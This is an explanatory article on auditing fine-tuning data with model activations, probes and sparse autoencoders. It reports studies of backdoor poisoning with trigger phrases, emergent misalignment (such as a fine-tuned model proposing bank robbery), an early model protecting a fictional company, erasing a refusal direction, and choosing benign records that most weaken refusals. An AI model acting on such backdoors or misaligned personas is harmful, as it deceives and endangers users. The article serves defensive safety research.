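# Using model internals to audit training and fine-tuning datasets for alignment problems

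## Faults in training data and what a model's activations show

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller, more selective set of examples that shape how it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Faults in those examples can carry over into the model's behaviour. A data audit is a search for these faults, either before training or after the model has misbehaved, so that developers can remove or correct the examples responsible.

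Many audits examine only the text. People read samples, programs search for known strings, or a second language model grades each record. Other methods use a model's internals. As a model processes an example, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which contain information about the example's content and, to some degree, about what the model would learn from it.

### Fine-tuning data

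Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Each record pairs a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", with one response, such as "Blot it with a clean cloth, then soak the shirt in cold water." Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the response more probable given the text before it. The procedure treats every response as correct, so the model also learns the responses' tone, formatting and mistakes.

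A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For the prompt "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?", the chosen response might be "No, the mixture gives off chlorine gas" and the rejected one "Yes, it makes a stronger cleaner." Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. People or other models can supply the responses and the labels. The preference set behind OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, has about 378,000 pairs with responses from 20 models, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study from the interpretability company Goodfire.

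Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without first building a separate reward model. For a prompt x with chosen response y₊ and rejected response y₋, Rafailov and colleagues minimise

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before DPO (usually the SFT model), σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far π may drift from π₀. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The update therefore depends on how the two responses differ, so the model can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. The formula also gives more weight to pairs that the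 current model ranks opposite to their labels. If the rest of the data has taught the right ranking, a pair with reversed labels affects the update more than a correctly labeled one.

### Four kinds of fault

A wrong label marks the worse response as the better one. *RE-PO* (2025) introduces a training method that gives less weight to doubtful labels. It shows a pair from a public preference dataset in which the prompt asks for only a single integer from 1 to 14. The chosen response starts with the correct number, 13, but continues with a long series of extra problems and explanations, many of them wrong. The method assigned that label a confidence of about 0.037.

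Contamination is content that should not be in the dataset. Often it is leaked test items, which inflate benchmark scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, checked the models' training data against 208 benchmarks by searching for shared short sequences of text, and removed 88,625 documents. The supervised fine-tuning data for reasoning had the highest contamination rate, at 0.026% of documents.

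Unwanted training data can also make a model act as if a fictional scenario were real. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of the model that sometimes wrote as if it had to protect the interests of "Jones Foods", a fictional poultry company from one of Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI. About 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Extra training on the same prompts with normal answers removed most, but not all, of the behaviour.

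In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants examples that teach the model a hidden or harmful behaviour, often a backdoor that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a fine-tuning set from harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger phrase and compliant answers. After training on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered harmful questions that included the trigger but still refused those without it. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In pretraining experiments by the same group, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish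 after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A spurious pattern is a property that correlates with the labels although nobody meant to reward it. If annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long and full of lists, the labels will also correlate with length and lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such features in 2,500 examples of preference training data, using a token count for length and a yes-or-no check for list formatting. It warned that a preference model may amplify a modest correlation in the data into a much stronger one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) linked the same mechanism to excessive formatting and to sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily.

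### Why reading the text may not be enough

The most obvious obstacle is volume, since nobody can carefully read hundreds of thousands of pairs. Reading individual records can also miss a spurious pattern, because each record may be acceptable on its own even when the labels as a group favour longer answers. String searches miss leaked test items that someone has paraphrased or translated. For that reason, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also compared texts by meaning and used an LLM judge (a language model that scores text according to written instructions) to decide which samples to drop. This removed 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the post-training data.

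Faulty training data can also cause harm in areas the data doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code, and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers (correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong), fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately, and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts. Both kinds of wrong answer produced misalignment and the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model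 fine-tuned on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who audits data by reading it. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong data gave more absurd answers, which the graders set aside as incoherent. The overall effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The clearest cases came from synthetic data. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

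Data with no planted fault can also weaken a model's refusals. In one test in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary public instruction dataset raised harmful outputs by about 2% while greatly improving instruction following.

In the extreme case, called subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text that shows no trace of it. For example, a researcher prompts a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tunes a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes comes to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model, so the effect may matter less where developers train every parameter.

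A record's effect also depends on the model that learns from it. As Kowal and colleagues point out, a record that resembles what the model would have written anyway changes the model little, and you can't tell from the record's text what the model would have written.

### Activations, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers. To score a whole record, researchers often average the activations of the response's tokens at one layer into a single vector.

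A direction is a fixed vector in a model's activation space that tracks a trait or concept. A common way to find one is the difference in means, which runs two contrasting sets of text through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. What the direction measures therefore depends on the texts used. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to find a direction for refusal. Erasing it from the activations made chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests largely stop refusing them, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A single direction may still be too coarse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinct, with the directions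 for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability.

The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how strongly the trait is present. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Suppose the vectors have three entries instead of several thousand, the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation of a training response is (2, 1, 5). The dot product, called the projection, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. If the model's own response to the same prompt has the activation (0.5, −1, 5), its projection is 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.5. The projection difference is 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5, which suggests that training on this record would push the model towards the trait. The third entry of each activation has no effect because the direction is zero there. Some methods instead use cosine similarity, which divides the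 dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only the angle between them matters. For the training response, that gives 2.0 / 5.48, or about 0.37.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a language model write responses that strongly showed a behaviour and others that strongly lacked it. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their activations. Their score for a training document x is

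s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the document's average activation, μ is the average over all the training documents, and ŵ is the direction from the regression, scaled to length one. The score is again a dot product. The fitting step replaces the simple subtraction of two averages.

Directions and probes both require someone to specify what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly removes that requirement. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction, and people can name many features by reading the texts on which they are most active. One might be named "refuses the request". Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They named one of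 these "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. This test matters because a feature's name is an interpretation and can be wrong. Large dictionaries also tend to split one recognisable behaviour across many narrow features, which Bhalla and colleagues address by grouping features that are active together.

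### How an audit runs

The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Some take it from sources other than activations, as with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The steps around the score stay much the same:

1. Run every training example through a model and record its activations at a chosen layer.
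2. Turn each record's activations into a score, such as a projection.
3. Rank the dataset by score.
4. Read the records at the top and bottom of the ranking. A high score means only that the activations match the direction, and the record may still be harmless.
5. Edit the data by removing, relabelling or down-weighting the suspect records.
6. Retrain the model from the same starting point.
7. Measure whether the behaviour has changed, and whether general ability has suffered.

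Steps 5 to 7 make up the retraining test, which provides most of the evidence. Kowal and colleagues retrain one model without the highest-scoring examples and another without the lowest-scoring ones. If the ranking is right, the trait should weaken in the first model and strengthen in the second.

The test also needs a comparison with random removal. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 records of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 records at random brought the rate down to 13.9%, while deleting the 6,000 that a probe ranked highest brought it down to 2.7%. Rosser and Lee had much less success on a sample of ordinary SFT data. For behaviours such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the top-ranked tenth of the data generally did no better than removing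 a random tenth, with refusal the main exception. A ranking that looks persuasive on inspection may therefore be a poor guide to what the model learned from the data.

Audits also differ in whether they start from a named fault. Some build a direction for a fault chosen in advance, such as sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. These audits can be sensitive, but they miss anything the auditor did not think of. Others search without a named fault, for instance by finding the SAE features that most separate chosen from rejected responses, and people then decide which results are a problem. Ai2 (2026) gives an example from Goodfire's work on Dolci, the preference data for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Preference training had made the model more compliant with harmful requests, which developers already test for. It had also made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters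 relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a behavior nobody had a test for.

Auditing a dataset before training can prevent a bad training run, but the auditor has to predict how the data will change a model that has not yet seen it. Two results suggest this may be feasible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and still work in the finished chat model, so an auditor can extract them well before fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test prompts before a narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward.

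An audit after training starts from an observed change and can build its direction from that change. Goodfire subtracted the activations of the SFT model's responses from those of the DPO model's responses to the same prompts. This method requires both versions of the model and the training data, and someone must first notice the harm. To reduce the need for someone to notice it first, Goodfire also grouped test prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their activation differences, without naming a fault in advance. Increased compliance with harmful requests appeared among the clusters, but the researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have led them to the specific behaviour they had set out to explain.

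## Scoring examples against a known trait direction

When an auditor already suspects a trait, such as recklessness or flattery, the simplest method is to build a direction for that trait and score each training example by its projection onto that direction. The scores depend on how the auditor builds the direction and whether they use the model's own answer as a baseline.

### Building a direction from contrasting responses

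A common recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows it in these steps:

1. Write instructions that ask the model to show the trait, and others that ask for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. The study used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, a model playing an evil character might advise keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.
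3. Have an LLM judge score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail on either.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, at one chosen layer.
5. Take the difference in means between the two groups of answers.

Researchers usually check the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model generates text. If the trait grows stronger, the direction affects behaviour. Steering doesn't test whether the direction ranks training examples correctly, which an audit also requires.

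With this method, the two groups of answers differ in wording as well as in the trait. If the reckless answers also happen to be shorter, the direction will partly track length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by generating each response under a neutral instruction, then running the model on it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The words of the response are identical both times, so any difference in activations comes from the description. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses only the activation at the last token before the response begins.

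### Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found their "toxic persona" feature without naming a trait first. They started from models that had already become misaligned and searched for what had changed inside them:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and calculated how much the average activity of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features had changed.
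2. They ranked the features by their increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment, and confirmed that subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced it.
4. They named each of the ten from the texts on which it was most active.

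The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Several of the others concerned sarcasm, including one most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. None of the ten is about car maintenance or computer code, the subjects of some of the training data, so an auditor who guessed the trait from the subject of the data would probably have built a less useful direction. An auditor can score examples with a feature's direction just as with a difference in means.

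The search requires a misaligned model and prompts that reveal the misalignment. Wang and colleagues partly removed the need for these prompts by measuring the increase in feature activations on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the researchers needed the prompts to test how the features affected behaviour.

The same group varied the share of bad records in a dataset of 6,000. Activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially once 300 records (5%) contained insecure code or bad health advice, even though the behavioural test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the records were bad for health advice, or 75% for code. Because this measurement scores a fine-tuned model, a developer could use it to detect that something in the data was wrong, but not to identify the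 300 bad records.

### Raw projection and projection difference

Kowal and colleagues write the two projection scores as follows, where v is the direction and a(x, y) is the activation of response y to prompt x:

raw projection = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response. *Persona Vectors* uses the projection difference as its score. Kowal and colleagues derive both scores as approximations to an influence function.

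The two can rank the same examples in opposite orders. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction for recklessness:

| | Training activation | Own-answer activation | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Example B | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The model's own answers project to 1.7 for A and 0.4 for B. A therefore ranks first by raw projection, but B ranks first by projection difference.

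Example A might be a request for a speech by a reckless film villain. The training response is very reckless, but the model would have written nearly the same thing, so training on it would change the model little. Example B might be a question about mixing medicines. Its training response is less extreme, but the model would have answered cautiously, so training on it would push the model much further towards recklessness. The projection difference accounts for this by subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt, the projection of the model's own answer. If these baselines were all equal, ranking by projection difference would give the same order as ranking by raw projection. Here A's baseline is 1.3 higher than B's, which is more than A's lead of 0.6 in raw projection, so B has the larger projection difference.

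Projection difference uses a better baseline than raw projection but takes more computing time, because the model has to write an answer to every prompt in the dataset. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 57 seconds for raw projection and 142 seconds for projection difference. At those speeds, 100,000 examples would take about 1.6 hours and 3.9 hours. The extra time does not always improve results, since each score did better on some datasets in their retraining tests.

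### Whether the direction exists before fine-tuning

Both scores come from running the data through the model before fine-tuning. They therefore rely on the assumption that the model already has a direction for the trait and that fine-tuning will move it along that direction.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports the first assumption. It extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering with the evil direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. The traits may have emerged earlier than the study could detect, because the extraction method only works once a model can write coherent text.

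The directions also kept changing during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. Directions that differ this much could rank a dataset's examples quite differently, so an auditor would do better to extract the direction from the exact model to be fine-tuned. The study did not score any training examples or fine-tuning runs.

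Nadaf tested both assumptions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. For each of four domains, including code, finance and sports, Nadaf extracted a subspace (here, a set of four directions) that separates reckless from careful speakers. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces. Most of the overlap lay outside the directions for writing style.

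After fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout training, this fell to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The effects are large and the controls are good, but the results come from a single model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have prevented it from acting as any kind of bad adviser. That would still be consistent with the bad data acting through this subspace, but it would remain unclear how specific the subspace is to broad misalignment.

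Nadaf also scored datasets using the first training update instead of activations. The score measures how far that update would shift probability towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Insecure code scored higher than the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. However, ordinary chat data scored higher than the insecure code, so an auditor comparing datasets by this score would have flagged the harmless chat data first.

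### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Even if a direction controls misalignment, it may not predict how much harm a dataset will do. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data that is false but not otherwise harmful. It used wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After fine-tuning on the mildest level in mathematics, 4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after fine-tuning on the most extreme level.

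Before training, they also calculated the average raw projection of each of the 20 datasets onto eight trait directions. Within a domain, the dishonesty direction ranked the five levels in nearly the right order, with a median rank correlation of 0.80 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Across all 20 datasets, the correlation between the dishonesty projection and misalignment after training was only 0.05. Each domain had its own baseline. For example, the sports answers projected below zero on dishonesty however wrong they were.

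This resembles Example A, where a high raw score mostly reflected the prompt. Subtracting the model's own answers might remove some of the difference between domains, but these correlations come from raw projections. Two other directions worked better across domains, with correlations of 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. An auditor would have needed to know beforehand which of the eight directions to trust.

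A second experiment removed the differences between domains. For each of 12 well-known facts, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built two datasets that taught the same falsehood. For the first, they told a model to give answers based on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They deleted these instructions before training, leaving only ordinary questions and answers. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

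The researchers then projected both datasets for seven of the facts onto the trait directions and subtracted the projection of a matched truthful dataset, a measure close to the projection difference. Both datasets scored higher than the truthful one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. Only sycophancy was reliably higher in the more harmful dataset for all seven facts, and that may reflect the assertive style the instructions had asked for. On three of the facts, the less harmful dataset scored higher on the evil direction. The projections could therefore be used to detect that the data was false, but they were poor predictors of how much harm it would do.

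The study proposes that misalignment grows when a model learns to state something it still represents as false. A truthfulness probe applied after fine-tuning supported this. For data from the first method, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly the model still believed the true fact, excluding one outlier about Pluto. This measurement requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't replace a score calculated before fine-tuning.

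Another way to forecast from activations is to simulate the data's effect. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the activations of a whole dataset, add the result to the untrained model's activations while it answers test questions, and count the unwanted answers. They tested this on Qwen3-14B with training data that promoted a preference for an animal, a place or a politician without visibly referring to it. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the promoted favourite.

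| Promoted favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the forecast for New York City had the wrong direction. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added activation and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the true outcome, a developer could not choose the strength this way before training the model. The method scores a whole dataset, and the researchers leave scoring individual examples to future work.

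*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasts are also possible without activations. A language model reads and rates the data, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a probability. The forecasts have an AUROC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Any method that adds up scores for individual examples also assumes that the examples act independently. Nadaf tested a possible exception by keeping the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and spreading it across four domains. The main measure was the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts. It rose by 128.2 after training on the mixture, compared with 115.6 when Nadaf trained on each domain separately and added the four weight changes. A mixture of harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2, so most of the rise did not come from bad content.

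The remaining difference of about 13 is statistically reliable but well below the threshold of 44 that Nadaf set in advance for a sizeable effect. When the measure also accounted for changes in the probability of aligned answers, the comparison with the added weight changes reversed. In the models' written answers, the four-domain mixture produced 26.9% misalignment and the single domains averaged 15.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. These results give some evidence that bad data does more harm when it covers several topics, but not enough to justify correcting example scores for it.

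### Scoring the training run

A developer can also apply trait directions to the model while it trains. This can show when a run has started to go wrong, although it does not examine the data.

Nghiem and colleagues built directions for seven traits, which were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They saved a checkpoint every ten training steps, ran 115 neutral prompts through it and averaged the activations. They then projected this average onto the seven directions and subtracted the projections measured before fine-tuning, to get how far the model had drifted along each direction. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they used earlier runs with known outcomes to fit a function that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

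They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets. At 217 of these, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, which the researchers counted as dangerous. They compared the seven traits with a single "evil" direction in the style of *Persona Vectors*:

| Directions | Type of function | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 4 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 0.989 |
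| Seven traits | Linear | 36 of 217 | 53 of 251 | 0.936 |
| Single evil direction | Linear | 8 of 217 | 64 of 251 | 0.939 |

The best version of the monitor is clearly more accurate than the single direction. But much of that advantage depends on the random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn that particular combinations of traits are dangerous. A linear function of the seven traits ranked checkpoints no better than the evil direction and missed more of the dangerous ones. The choice of traits also matters. When the researchers replaced the seven with unrelated properties such as formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

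The researchers tested whether the monitor was only detecting that the model had changed. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe data caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous data in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but the monitor raised a false alarm at only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

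The alarm gave little advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behavioural threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. Its main benefit is that it takes fewer resources than repeatedly testing the model's behaviour, once the developer has the labelled runs it learns from. Its performance also varied between models. A random forest fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers refitted it on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4%. No version worked reliably on models that were already misaligned at the start.

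Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, also score a training run, but by its behaviour instead of its activations. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then had an LLM judge measure how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

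Here p_in is the rate in the training domain, p_out is the rate in another domain, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. For example, with made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 62% of questions in the other domain. If the medical rate were 50%, the predicted rate in the other domain would be about 31%.

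For each of the 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted all five models closely, with an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. A developer could use such a line to estimate how far a trait has spread after testing only one domain, if someone has already measured the same pair of domains in other models.

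Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line, while changing which layers were trained altered the slope. With medical advice as the training domain and home repairs as the other, Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains with unsafe answers, though sycophancy spread about equally either way. The same unsafe data can therefore do more or less damage outside its own topic depending on which layers are trained, which neither projection score reflects.

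## Finding ordinary fine-tuning examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly raised it to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5.

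Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Adding between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to around 20%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. Later researchers therefore asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others, and whether a developer could find them before training.

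### Matching examples to harmful references

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, were the first to search for ordinary fine-tuning examples that weaken refusals. They used keywords to remove malicious prompts and ready-made refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining records by their similarity to ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each paired with a compliant answer.

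They measured similarity in two ways. The first takes the activation of a record's last token at the model's final layer and computes its cosine similarity with the activations of the harmful references. The second uses gradients, which describe how training on a record would change the model's parameters:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient for record z, g_harm is the average gradient for the harmful references, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. Raw gradients favoured short responses, so the researchers normalised them.

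They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked records and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of those requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random records | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 records chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 records chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
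| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful records produced a rate of 65.8%. The records chosen from Alpaca also weakened refusals more than random ones did in three other models, including Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, although the records were ranked using Llama-2.

The activation method failed on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. The 100 records it ranked as most harmful gave a rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it ranked as least harmful. According to He et al., it failed because activations do not directly show how a record will update the model. Its lack of safe references may also have contributed. When the researchers left safe references out of the gradient score, the lowest-ranked Alpaca records did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones.

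### LARF: finding the layer that controls refusals

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, kept the activations but added safe references and a way to choose the layer. Their method, LARF, has five steps:

1. Collect 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time". Models wrongly refuse some of these, so the number of refusals is sensitive to small changes in the model.
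2. Take one layer at a time, multiply its weights by 1 + α, and count the refusals. Then multiply the original weights by 1 − α and count again. The researchers used α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and started at layer 11 because earlier work had found little sign of safety behaviour before it.
3. Calculate each layer's sensitivity and choose the layer with the highest value.
4. Run 100 harmful requests through the model, once with compliant answers and once with refusals. Average the final token's activation at the chosen layer for each group.
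5. Score every training record by how much closer its activation is to the compliant average than to the refusing one.

In symbols, the sensitivity of layer l and the score of record d are

k(l) = the larger of [c₊(α) − c₋(α)] / α over the two values of α

score(d) = cos(r_d, r_unsafe) − cos(r_d, r_safe)

where c₊ and c₋ are the refusal counts with strengthened and weakened weights, r_d is the record's activation, and r_unsafe and r_safe are the two averages. In Llama-3-8B, layer 13 had the highest sensitivity, at 370. That corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1, or 74 at α = 0.2.

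To check this choice, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca's records using each layer from 11 to 31 and trained Llama-3 on the top 1,000 from each ranking. Training on layer 13's top records produced the highest attack success rate on all three safety benchmarks. This is good evidence for the selection method, because the method's refusal counts involve no fine-tuning.

LARF's score is close to the raw projection from the previous section. Apart from how the vectors are scaled, it is the dot product of the record's activation with a direction that runs from refusals to compliant answers. The score does not account for what the model itself would have written.

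### DataShield: measuring the shift towards compliance

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that baseline. It first computes a compliance direction v at each layer as the difference between the mean activations for accepting and refusing responses to the same 100 harmful prompts.

They then choose the layer at which this direction best separates the two groups:

layer score = vᵀBv / vᵀ(B + W)v

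B is the covariance between the groups and W is the covariance within them, so the score is the share of the total variation along v that lies between the groups. Suppose two accepting responses project to 3 and 5, and two refusing responses project to −3 and −5. The group averages are 4 and −4, the variation is 64 between groups and 4 within them, and the layer score is 64/68, or about 0.94. If the accepting responses projected to 0 and 8 and the refusing responses to 0 and −8, the averages would be the same but the score would fall to 0.5.

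This procedure selected layer 14 for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 and layer 19 for Qwen2.5, in each case one layer higher than LARF's choice. LARF uses the output of its chosen layer, so the two methods may be using the same activations but numbering the layers differently.

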